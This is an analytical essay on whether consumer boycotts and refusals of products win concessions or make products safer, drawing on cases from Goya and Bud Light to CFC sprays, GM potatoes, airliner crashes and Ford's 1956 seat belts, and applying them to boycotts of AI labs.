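About 25% of these boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). King counted a company as conceding if it publicly acknowledged the protesters' concerns and promised, within six months, to meet their demands. The figure therefore includes any promises that companies later broke.

Some of the demands were cheap to meet. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and also announced that it would spend 35% more with minority businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a carmaker little, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to how often a lab would agree to delay a new model.

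### Press coverage and reputation

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts from the same period and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received more press attention. The effect was stronger for companies whose reputations had recently declined. More attention could still mean only a few articles. In the 2011 study, the five newspapers together published an average of 0.6 further articles about each target after the announcement, and never more than six.

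King also measured how investors reacted. For each company, he used the 239 days before the boycott to estimate how its share price usually moved with the market. He then predicted its return for the day of the announcement and the day after, and compared this with the actual return. On average, share prices ended up 0.46% lower than predicted, a loss of $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. When a new article about the boycott appeared, the share price did about 0.7 percentage points worse for each earlier article.

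When King used both press coverage and falling share prices to predict concessions, only coverage was statistically significant, and he concluded that the effect of share prices had become negligible. But adding coverage to the model didn't change the estimated size of the share-price effect, which had been only borderline significant without it. His results are therefore stronger evidence that coverage matters than that financial losses don't.

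King did not measure how much each boycott reduced sales. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), he said that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and the protesters are often not customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably ate little fried chicken before the boycott. Lost sales may therefore be a poor predictor of concessions because the losses are usually small, and a company might still respond to a large one.

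A company has reason to fear bad press even if sales hold up, because it needs a good reputation to keep employees and suppliers and to avoid regulation. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney for hiring few Latino executives. Local politicians backed the boycott, and at least five newspapers covered it. Disney's sales remained strong, but its share price fell 3.48% below the predicted level, and the company eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top positions. By contrast, a group of parents of murdered children boycotted Benetton in 2000 over advertisements featuring prisoners on death row. The group could not keep the story in the news, and the brand suffered little.

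Boycotts led by large organisations received over ten times as much further coverage as those led by informal groups, and celebrity support roughly quadrupled coverage. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of admired firms received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. Boycotts that named several companies won fewer concessions, which is discouraging for people who refuse every lab's tools, since no single lab can give them what they want.

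### What happened to sales

Researchers who have measured sales directly have found everything from a brief increase to a loss of perhaps a million cars.

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin American food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a *buycott*, deliberately buying the brand. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used individual consumers' purchase records to measure how sales changed after the remark. The boycott got more attention than the buycott on social media and in the press, but sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties before the increase disappeared within three weeks. A modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Latino shoppers,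 who are Goya's core customers and lean Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and fell more in Republican counties than in Democratic ones, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, a Harvard Business Review article by Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024). The gap later narrowed because sales in Democratic counties kept falling. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu suggest that shops and distributors had given Bud Light less shelf space. If so, the boycott also reduced purchases by people who had never joined it. Modelo Especial overtook Bud Light as America's best-selling beer within about two months, and Bud Light had not regained the lead a year later.

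Bud Light's sales were not rescued by a buycott, in which supporters buy a product to counter a boycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this to a statement by the brewer's US chief executive. Experts told ABC News that some LGBTQ advocates thought the company was giving in to its critics, which lost it support on the left as well.

Tesla's sales losses built up over years. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then helped run the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025. Democrats had been buying more Teslas than Republicans, and the gap widened until October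 2022, then began to shrink.

There are two estimates of the lost sales. The first assumes that the trend before October 2022 would have continued. Until then, an entirely Democratic county bought more Teslas per month than an entirely Republican one, and the gap was growing by about 0.15 cars a month for every 10,000 vehicles on the road. Afterward the gap shrank by about 0.05 a month, a change of roughly 0.2 from the earlier trend. By April 2025, 30 months later, the Democratic county was buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than that trend predicted. Over all counties and months, the loss comes to 1.02 million cars. The second estimate, which compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, is 1.26 million. Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in that period, so these estimates imply that its sales were 40% to 45% lower than they would otherwise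 have been. The effect was still growing when the data ended.

These totals are probably too high, though the change in direction after October 2022 is more convincing. Rivals released many new electric cars after 2022, and since Democrats buy more electric cars, these may have drawn more buyers away from Tesla in Democratic counties even without Musk's politics. The results for California also look implausible. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that without the Musk effect, Californians would have bought 139,700 more zero-emission vehicles in the first quarter of 2025, but by the state's count they bought about 96,000 in total.

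Musk endorsed the far-right German party Alternative für Deutschland in late 2024. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (2026) estimates that Tesla sold at least 6,500 fewer cars in Germany in the first half of 2025 as a result. Sales in right-leaning districts rose by up to 30% relative to left-leaning ones, but total sales fell.

| Case | Comparison | Effect on sales | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
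| Goya, 2020 | Before and after; Republican and Democratic counties | Up 22% | Under three weeks |
| Bud Light, 2023 | Before and after; Republican and Democratic counties | Down 28% over three months | Brand had not regained its lead after a year |
| Tesla in the US, 2022–2025 | Democratic and Republican counties; other electric and hybrid cars | 40–45% below the estimate without Musk's politics | Still growing after 30 months |

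Only some of the people behind these figures were taking part in a boycott. Someone who buys a Hyundai because they find Musk embarrassing may have no demand that Tesla could meet.

### How easy it is to switch

How easily customers can switch may explain part of the difference. A Bud Light drinker can buy a similar beer from the same shelf for about the same price. Choosing another brand is also fairly easy for someone already shopping for a car, and Gillingham and colleagues found that rivals sold about 0.98 more electric or hybrid cars for every sale Tesla lost. Selling a car one already owns is more trouble. In Germany, Tesla owners in left-leaning areas were no more likely to advertise their cars for sale than those in right-leaning areas, and IZA's *The Cost of Taking Sides* suggests that the cost of switching may have deterred them.

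*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* points to brand loyalty and switching costs among Goya's core customers. But most supermarkets sell other brands of beans, so a lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation. Goya's chief executive had made one remark, while Musk gave buyers new reasons to object for two and a half years. Goya also gained supporters who offset the customers it lost. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

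ChatGPT subscribers who joined the 2026 boycott could switch to another chatbot in minutes, so switching was more like changing beer brands than replacing a car they already owned. Switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one lab's models.

A boycott does more damage to its target when customers can easily switch to another product, but that product may serve their other goals less well. Gillingham and colleagues found that people in California who avoided Tesla, many of whom presumably cared about the climate, mostly bought cars that did not count towards the state's target for zero-emission vehicles, such as ordinary hybrids.

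### Boycotts of technology services

In January 2017, New York taxi drivers briefly stopped serving Kennedy airport to protest President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Uber announced that it had switched off its higher peak prices there, and critics accused it of undermining the strike. The hashtag #deleteUber spread across the country. *Out of Site* (Li, Alarcon and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Uber apologised and set aside money for drivers affected by the ban. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, also left Trump's business advisory council within a week. In the prospectus for its 2019 share sale, Uber acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using the service within days.

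Conditions favoured the boycott. Many customers already had the app of Uber's rival Lyft or could install it in a minute, and the press covered the story heavily. But Uber's employees were also pressing Kalanick to leave the council, so the customers weren't solely responsible for the outcome. Li and colleagues call the campaign's success an outlier, because online boycotts started by individuals rarely do a company much economic harm.

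Many people nonetheless say they have protested against technology companies. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2019), in *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?*, surveyed American internet users about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. In 2017, 9% of 463 respondents reported protesting against at least one of them. In 2019, 30% of 398 did, including 18% who were protesting against Facebook. Some of the increase is probably because the 2017 survey defined protest as stopping or greatly reducing use of a product, while the 2019 survey included any change in use.

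Many of these protesters were still users. They reported 93 cases of giving up a company's products and 129 of continuing to use them differently, most often with an ad blocker. Their most common reasons were that companies profit from users' data (59 cases) and privacy (57). The third, cost (43), has little to do with values. Another 19% of respondents wanted to protest but weren't doing so. A lack of alternatives was a major obstacle for them, and some stayed on Facebook to keep in touch with people.

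Even committed boycotters make exceptions. For *Out of Site*, Li and colleagues built a browser extension that hides or flags products from boycotted companies. They tested it with 42 members of two existing campaigns, some of whom set it to exempt Amazon.

### Why people leave boycotts to others

A successful boycott benefits people who never joined it. This creates a *free-rider problem*, in which each person does best by letting others make the sacrifice, and too few people make it. Suppose a company will make its product safer if 100,000 of its million customers boycott it. Boycotting costs each participant $10, and the improvement is worth $50 to every customer. Together the customers would gain $50 million at a cost of $1 million. But if one person's participation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive, that person's expected gain from joining is a twentieth of a cent. Someone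 who thinks only of their own gain will therefore keep buying.

In *The Boycott Puzzle* (2003), Andrew John and Jill Klein ask why anyone joins a boycott. They separate the free-rider problem from the simpler problem that one customer is too small for the company to notice. Some people overestimate their own influence. Others would feel guilty about buying the product, or think better of themselves for refusing it. Motives like these can sustain a boycott that is unlikely to succeed, but they also mean some participants will be satisfied with having refused, whatever the company does.

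People also decide whether to join a boycott partly by how many others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that, as a result, groups with nearly the same opinions can act very differently. In a group of 100 customers, one might boycott whatever happens, another might join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first customer starts and everyone else follows. But if the customer who was waiting for one other person waits for two instead, nobody follows the first customer, and the boycott ends with a single participant.

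Daniel Diermeier and Jan Van Mieghem apply similar reasoning to consumers in *Voting with Your Pocketbook* (2008). In their model, people repeatedly decide whether to join a boycott, and their decisions depend on how many others have joined, with some randomness. In models of this kind, surveys of disapproval poorly predict how many people will stop buying from a company. Publicity can help by showing people that others have joined, but it can backfire early on, when few have. Li and colleagues designed their extension to display each campaign's progress, so they included figures from their pilot testers to keep the first real users from seeing an empty campaign.

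### The boycotts that nobody studies

King's sample contains only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. David Baron (2003) points out that people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and a complete record would probably show that most fail. If, for example, one boycott in five gets national coverage, and a quarter of those succeed but only 2% of the rest do, the overall success rate is under 7%. King argues, perhaps rightly, that his sample if anything understates the effect of an organisation's size on press coverage, but this doesn't show that 25% of all boycotts succeed.

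Press coverage may also predict concessions without causing them. Journalists write more about serious misconduct, which also gives a company other reasons to change, such as lawsuits and unhappy staff. However, King stopped counting articles once a company conceded, so companies that gave in quickly had little time to accumulate coverage. That would make the effect of coverage look smaller than it is.

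The timing of a concession can also make a boycott look more effective than it was. In April 2025 Tesla reported that its quarterly profit had fallen by 71%, and Musk announced that he would spend much less time on government work from May. His temporary government post was limited to 130 days a year, which were due to run out at the end of May. Protesters could reasonably claim a victory, but he might have cut back without any protests.

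Companies also respond to boycotts with favourable publicity, which is easier than making a concession. Christian activists boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes they considered immoral, and after two months it bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". Such responses appear to be common. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that companies made significantly more public claims about their good works after becoming targets, which they interpret as a way to dilute bad press. An AI lab that publishes a new statement of safety principles during a boycott may be doing the same.

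Such gestures sometimes lead to wider reforms. King and his co-authors studied 300 large American companies and found that the companies that activists targeted most often were the most likely to make initial responses that led to such reforms, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*. But activists may have kept targeting the companies they thought were most likely to give way.

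## Did refusing earlier technologies make them safer?

Few of the boycotts in King's sample concerned problems with a product, so they are weak evidence on whether refusing a hazardous product makes it safer. Individual cases are more useful. Americans worried about aerosol sprays in the 1970s and genetically modified food in the 1990s. They also had good reason to worry about certain airliners after crashes, and about every car on sale in the 1950s. The resulting fall in sales ranged from large to almost none.

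### Aerosol sprays

In the early 1970s many spray cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that push out the deodorant or hairspray. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything, so they seemed ideal. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

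Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged afterward and can react again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

American sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs and related gases in 1973, according to *Fluorocarbons*, a Food and Drug Administration environmental impact statement by Hoffmann and Klauder. That was about 30% of the world's emissions of these gases from all uses. Three-quarters of the American spray emissions came from hair products, antiperspirants and deodorants, so American shoppers could substantially reduce these emissions by changing which toiletries they bought.

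Many consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays. Manufacturers told the FDA that their sales of CFCs for sprays had fallen by 40% in three years, which brought emissions down to about 300 million pounds in 1977. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while a packaging consultant quoted in Healthcare Packaging's *A Fresh Take on Aerosols* puts the drop at a third. The estimates may differ partly because companies could keep selling spray cans with a different gas inside. The manufacturers' figure is the most useful for judging safety because it measures sales of the gas that did the damage.

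Some spray makers stopped using CFCs before any federal rule required it. On June 17, 1975, Sam Johnson, the head of Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines, according to SC Johnson. One industry executive urged him to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Other large consumer-goods companies soon followed Johnson Wax. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that these moves put up to 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had been trying to persuade Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for more research.

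Federal agencies moved more slowly. In the summer of 1975 the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission each turned down a petition to restrict CFC sprays. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger but advised waiting up to two years before regulating. The agencies announced a phase-out the next month instead of waiting, because most sprays were only conveniences. They issued the ban in March 1978, and from October 15 manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. In *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), EPA told consumers that they might not notice a difference, because many producers had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps.

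According to the Federal Register (1993), the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%. Annual use fell by 485 to 496 million pounds in total, depending on whether that percentage is measured from the 1973 or the 1977 level. But about 211 million pounds of that drop, a little over two-fifths, came before the ban.

Consumers were not the only cause of the two-fifths fall. Hoffmann and Klauder attribute the early fall partly to public concern and partly to a 1977 industry advertising campaign that promoted other kinds of dispenser. Companies also had reason to expect a ban. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, the month of Johnson's announcement, and a federal task force suggested that national restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978. A deodorant maker that switched in 1976 may have been thinking about its customers, the law or its costs. The alternatives were evidently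 not expensive, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) expected consumers to save at least $58 million.

Europe provides a rough comparison. The public in most European countries was fairly indifferent to the ozone problem, according to Sunstein, and governments there settled for voluntary codes. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. The comparison can't separate the effect of shoppers' choices from that of legislation, because worry about ozone led Americans to change what they bought and also pushed their legislators to act. But it suggests that without that worry, neither shoppers nor legislators would have acted so early.

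Sunstein says so many Americans changed their habits because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up. A shopper could buy a roll-on deodorant instead.

Refrigerators and air conditioners also used CFCs, and people were unwilling to give up these appliances. Public interest faded once the ban on sprays took effect. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed regulating the remaining uses, but the proposal failed, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in use. Countries did not agree to cut production until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

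The earlier refusals may have made that agreement easier by making CFCs less profitable, which left producers such as DuPont with less to lose. After spray makers stopped buying CFCs, American producers had more factories than they needed, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont came to support international limits in 1986 largely because it expected to earn more from substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much.

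Some customers never went back to buying spray cans. According to the packaging consultant, many Americans still believed 26 years after the ban that the cans contained CFCs, and felt guilty about buying them.

### Genetically modified food

In 1995 the agricultural company Monsanto launched the NewLeaf potato, which was given a microorganism's gene to make the plant toxic to the Colorado potato beetle. American regulators had approved it, and nobody had shown that eating it was harmful. But many people disliked the idea of genetically modified food, and consumer groups questioned whether it was safe.

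Few shoppers could refuse the NewLeaf, a genetically modified potato, because fries and crisps weren't labelled with the potato variety. The companies that bought potatoes refused on their behalf. In 2000 Frito-Lay, which makes Lay's crisps, asked its farmers not to grow modified potatoes, according to *Monsantos Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled*, a press report on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. Ronald Offutt, one of the country's largest growers, supplied the potato flakes for Pringles, then a Procter & Gamble brand. About a fifth of his company's potatoes were genetically modified. Procter & Gamble asked how long it would take to supply only conventional ones, and Offutt gave up modified potatoes altogether, according to the same report.

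McDonald's, Burger King and the frozen-food company McCain also turned down the potatoes. Farmers had planted about 50,000 acres of NewLeaf in 1999, roughly 5% of the American crop. The next year output fell by about 80%, according to *Monsanto Drops Its Biotech Potato*, and in March 2001 Monsanto confirmed that it would stop selling the seed (Kilman, 2001, *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs*).

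These buyers had so much influence because about 60% of American potatoes become fries or crisps, and because a farmer has to choose a variety months before selling the crop. Suppose NewLeaf saves a farmer $50 an acre on insecticide, but the farmer will lose $2,000 an acre if the buyer rejects the harvest. A 2.5% chance of rejection would cancel the saving. A large buyer can therefore discourage farmers from planting the potato without banning it, by making them nervous that their crop will be rejected, as Procter & Gamble's question did.

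Grist reported that high prices had also made farmers lukewarm about NewLeaf, and its share of the seed market never passed 5%. But its acreage had grown fivefold between 1996 and 1999, so price alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 80% in a year. Dave Hammond, a former manager at Monsanto's potato subsidiary, said that farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it", according to CropChoice.

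Probably none of this made food safer. Most food executives believed the technology was safe, IATP reports, but knew it put many customers off. They were protecting their brands from customers' fears, whether or not those fears were justified. Farmers who gave up NewLeaf still had to control the beetle, usually by spraying insecticide, so the refusal may even have increased a known risk.

The companies also chose the crop that was easiest to give up, since nearly all potatoes were still conventional. Food companies found modified soybeans far harder to refuse, because they made up half of the American soybean crop and went into many more foods.

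More recently, McDonald's rejected a potato that the agricultural company J.R. Simplot engineered to bruise less and produce less of a possible carcinogen when fried (Agri Marketing's *McDonald's Rejects New GMO Potatoes, Developer J.R. Simplot Seeking Other Markets*). Fortune (2016) reported that a disease-resistant Simplot potato could cut pesticide spraying by 25% to 45%. People who refuse a whole technology because they think it unsafe will also refuse versions that might be safer than what they eat now.

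In 1993 the FDA approved rbST, a synthetic growth hormone that Monsanto sold to dairy farmers to make their cows produce more milk. The FDA concluded that the milk was safe to drink. Many people told pollsters that they would drink less of it, but Lorna Aldrich and Noel Blisard, of the US Department of Agriculture, found no effect on national milk consumption (*Consumer Acceptance of Biotechnology*, 1998).

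Shoppers who objected could buy milk labelled as coming from untreated cows, often at a higher price. Large buyers later made that choice for all their customers. In 2007 and 2008, Starbucks, Kroger and Walmart's store brand switched to milk from untreated cows, and Monsanto sold the hormone business. Department of Agriculture surveys show that the share of American dairy cows receiving the hormone fell from about 22% in 2002 to 15% in 2014.

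The hormone's best-documented harm was a higher risk of udder infections in cows. Canada refused to approve it in 1999 over animal health, and the European Union banned it, but the United States never did. The American retailers' decision probably spared some cows an infection, but there is much less reason to think it protected anyone who drank the milk.

### Air travel after crashes

Airliner crashes are widely reported, and the harm is obvious. On May 25, 1979, a DC-10 lost an engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Within two weeks, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every American DC-10 for about five weeks. Investigators found that the airline's maintenance work had damaged the engine mounting. Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso found little evidence that passengers avoided the DC-10 after it returned to service (*After the Crash*, 1983). After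 another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, Barnett and two colleagues found that passengers did avoid the aircraft, but mostly for only a couple of months.

Passengers could also punish an airline for a crash by no longer flying with it. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash but not the loss of customers, so economists have asked whether the fear of losing customers keeps airlines careful. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared the number of people who flew with each airline after a crash with an estimate of how many would have flown if the crash had not happened. They found little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Share prices fell, but by very little compared with the total harm the crashes caused.

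In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage put the average loss in share value at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

This incentive is weak. Suppose a new inspection would lower an airline's chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point a year, and a crash would kill 100 people. The inspection would save one life a year on average. If a crash costs shareholders $4.5 million, they gain only $45,000 a year from the inspection. If it costs them the full $40 million in lost sales, they gain $400,000. An airline that cared only about this penalty would reject the inspection if it cost $500,000 a year, although most people would consider that a low price for saving a life.

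Aircraft manufacturers seem to lose somewhat more. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) found that they lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Lawsuits and regulation did not appear to explain all of that loss, so Chalk concluded that market forces also encourage safety. In *Market forces and airline safety*, however, Scheraga and Ornstein attributed large movements in airline share prices after accidents to investors who treat the shares as short-term investments. They concluded that these movements give airlines no direct reason to become safer.

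Passengers have sensible reasons not to react more strongly. Crashes are so rare that even an airline that has just had one is usually very safe, and many travellers don't know what type of aircraft they will fly on. Driving instead may also be more dangerous. It is over 100 times as hazardous as flying per mile, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. Many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths over the next year (*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, 2006).

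Passengers had a stronger reason to refuse to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Passengers could have avoided the aircraft during the more than four months between the crashes, but airlines continued to fill it. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second crash.

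The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and the agency required new pilot training. The next month Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. By early 2020 Boeing had estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than any manufacturer had ever lost because passengers avoided its planes.

Passengers still had some influence. The Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel an order for 49 Boeing 737 MAX planes because its passengers had lost confidence in them, and some American airlines promised to rebook anyone who did not want to fly on one. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the travel site Kayak reported a fifteenfold rise in the use of a filter that hides MAX flights. The rise is weak evidence of how many people changed their bookings, since few had used the filter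 before.

Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, but that airlines seldom compete on it openly.

### Ford's safety campaign

Car buyers in 1955 could not refuse unsafe cars in favor of safe ones, because no manufacturer made a car that was safe by modern standards. Traffic accidents were killing nearly 40,000 Americans a year. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to be seriously injured as those who stayed inside, contradicting the popular belief that it was better to be "thrown clear". Ford then tested whether customers would reward a company for selling a safer car.

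*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes how Ford promoted safety in its 1956 models. The cars came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of the total, about $7 million, to promote safety.

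Demand for the options surprised the company. Before the campaign, its suppliers had been making about 50 seat-belt buckles a month, mostly for aircraft. Ford now wanted 1,000 a day. It later compared the first-year popularity of several options:

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
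| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The comparison makes the safety features look more popular than they were, because an automatic transmission cost many times as much as some padding. The figures also mean that at least 86% of buyers turned down seat belts. But belts were uncomfortable and unfamiliar at the time, so this hardly supports the industry's claim that customers didn't care about safety.

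General Motors (GM), Ford's largest rival, had opposed seat belts, but Ford's campaign to customers led GM to start offering them as an option late in 1955. Many belts were of poor quality, however. Consumers Union, an independent testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed, including belts offered on new Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buyers could not tell a good belt from a bad one by looking, and car makers had helped to block an early attempt to set a common standard.

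In late January 1956, four months after the launch, Ford's top managers told their staff to play down safety and promote styling and performance. The company gave poor sales as the reason, and car makers began repeating the phrase "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955), also reports that the campaign did not increase sales.

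The sales figures don't show that the safety campaign reduced Ford's sales either. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet, a GM brand, had restyled its cars that year while Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might have expected to do worse. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars. In a company survey, 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford. That would be a similar number of people, but many of them might have bought a Ford anyway. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to Chevrolet, and that most buyers "just tuned out".

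Ford may have retreated for other reasons. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop, fearing that talk of crashes would put people off driving. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* mentions another theory, that Ford had more exciting things to advertise. Whatever the reason, executives throughout the industry concluded that customers would not pay for safety. Companies act on what their managers believe about customers, and these managers kept their belief despite evidence against it.

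Most of the later improvement came from legal requirements. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and federal standards required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Charles Kahane, of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that belts saved about 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012 (*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, 2015).

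Ronan claims that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and so caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That figure is far too high. It relies on Ford's estimate that belts would save 20,000 lives a year if every car had them and everyone wore them. In 1984, when New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts, only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore them. At that rate, belts in every car would have saved about 28,000 lives over ten years.

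Drivers also rejected a safety feature, which made cars less safe. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. This infuriated so many drivers that Congress quickly barred regulators from requiring the feature.

### Four conditions for success

The cases suggest that four conditions might help a refusal make a product safer: people can see or easily imagine the hazard, they have a ready substitute, a few large buyers pass consumers' doubts on to the producer, and a regulator then extends the change to people who didn't refuse.

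| Case | Visible hazard | Ready substitute | Large buyers pass on doubts | Regulator follows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerosol sprays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CFCs nearly disappeared from sprays |
| NewLeaf potato | Feared, not shown | Yes | Yes | No | Monsanto withdrew it |
| Hormone-treated milk | Feared by drinkers, shown in cows | Yes | Yes, after years | Not in the US | Hormone use fell |
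| DC-10 and 737 MAX | Yes | Sometimes | A little | Acted before most passengers | The FAA grounded the aircraft until it was satisfied |
| Cars, 1956 | Yes, but misunderstood | No | No | Ten years later | Seat belts became compulsory |

Having an easy substitute seems to matter more than how visible the hazard is. Plane crashes are highly visible, yet passengers hardly reacted to them, while fear of an unproven danger drove the NewLeaf potato off the market. People respond to the hazard they perceive, and how strongly they respond depends a great deal on what they would have to give up. Refusal spread where people or companies could easily switch, as with sprays, potatoes and milk, and it mostly failed with refrigerators, soybeans and air travel.

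When large buyers reject a product, even slight public unease can cause the producer a large loss. Buyers do this most readily to protect their brands, so their decisions can be as badly informed as the public's. Food companies, for example, dropped the NewLeaf potato without any evidence that it had harmed anyone.

Regulators made the most difference where the hazard was real. They removed more than half of the CFCs from sprays and put seat belts in the cars of drivers who would never have ordered them. They sometimes acted without refusals, as when the FAA grounded aircraft that passengers were still willing to board. The aerosol case is the only one in which consumers refused first, producers then changed their products, and a regulator completed the change. Five well-known cases can't establish which conditions are necessary.

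### Which conditions hold for AI tools?

Some AI risks are easier for users to see than others. A chatbot missing signs that a child is suicidal is as easy to picture as skin cancer, and parents can act on it. Users can't easily see weapons risks or rushed testing. Refusals are therefore more likely to lead to better protection for children than to more careful testing for rare disasters.

AI tools have many substitutes, but most come from other labs and may carry many of the same risks. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude is more like choosing a Chevrolet over a Ford in 1955 than like replacing a spray can with a roll-on. Customers also can't judge a model's safeguards any better than car buyers could judge a seat belt.

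People who refuse AI tools can avoid the hazard by using older tools or working unaided. How hard this is depends on the task. Giving up an AI image for a birthday card is easy, like giving up a spray can, but for a programmer who works all day with an AI assistant, giving it up is more like doing without a refrigerator.

The condition that AI meets most clearly is that labs have a few very large customers. It is less certain that these customers will pass on the public's doubts. Procter & Gamble had its own snacks to protect, but a bank that uses a model to write internal software has little to fear from its own customers. Schools, publishers and health services are more likely to object, because the people they serve notice when they use AI. The soybean example suggests that objecting early would be easier for them, since food companies could abandon a modified crop with 5% of the market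 but not one with half.

How far regulators would follow people who refuse AI is unclear. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but no American agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft. If legislators consider new limits, refusers may be able to help them as American shoppers helped the agencies in the 1970s. By 1978 so many people had managed without CFC sprays that nobody could plausibly say a ban would cause hardship. A school district that teaches for a year without a chatbot could provide similar evidence about how much hardship a limit on AI would cause.

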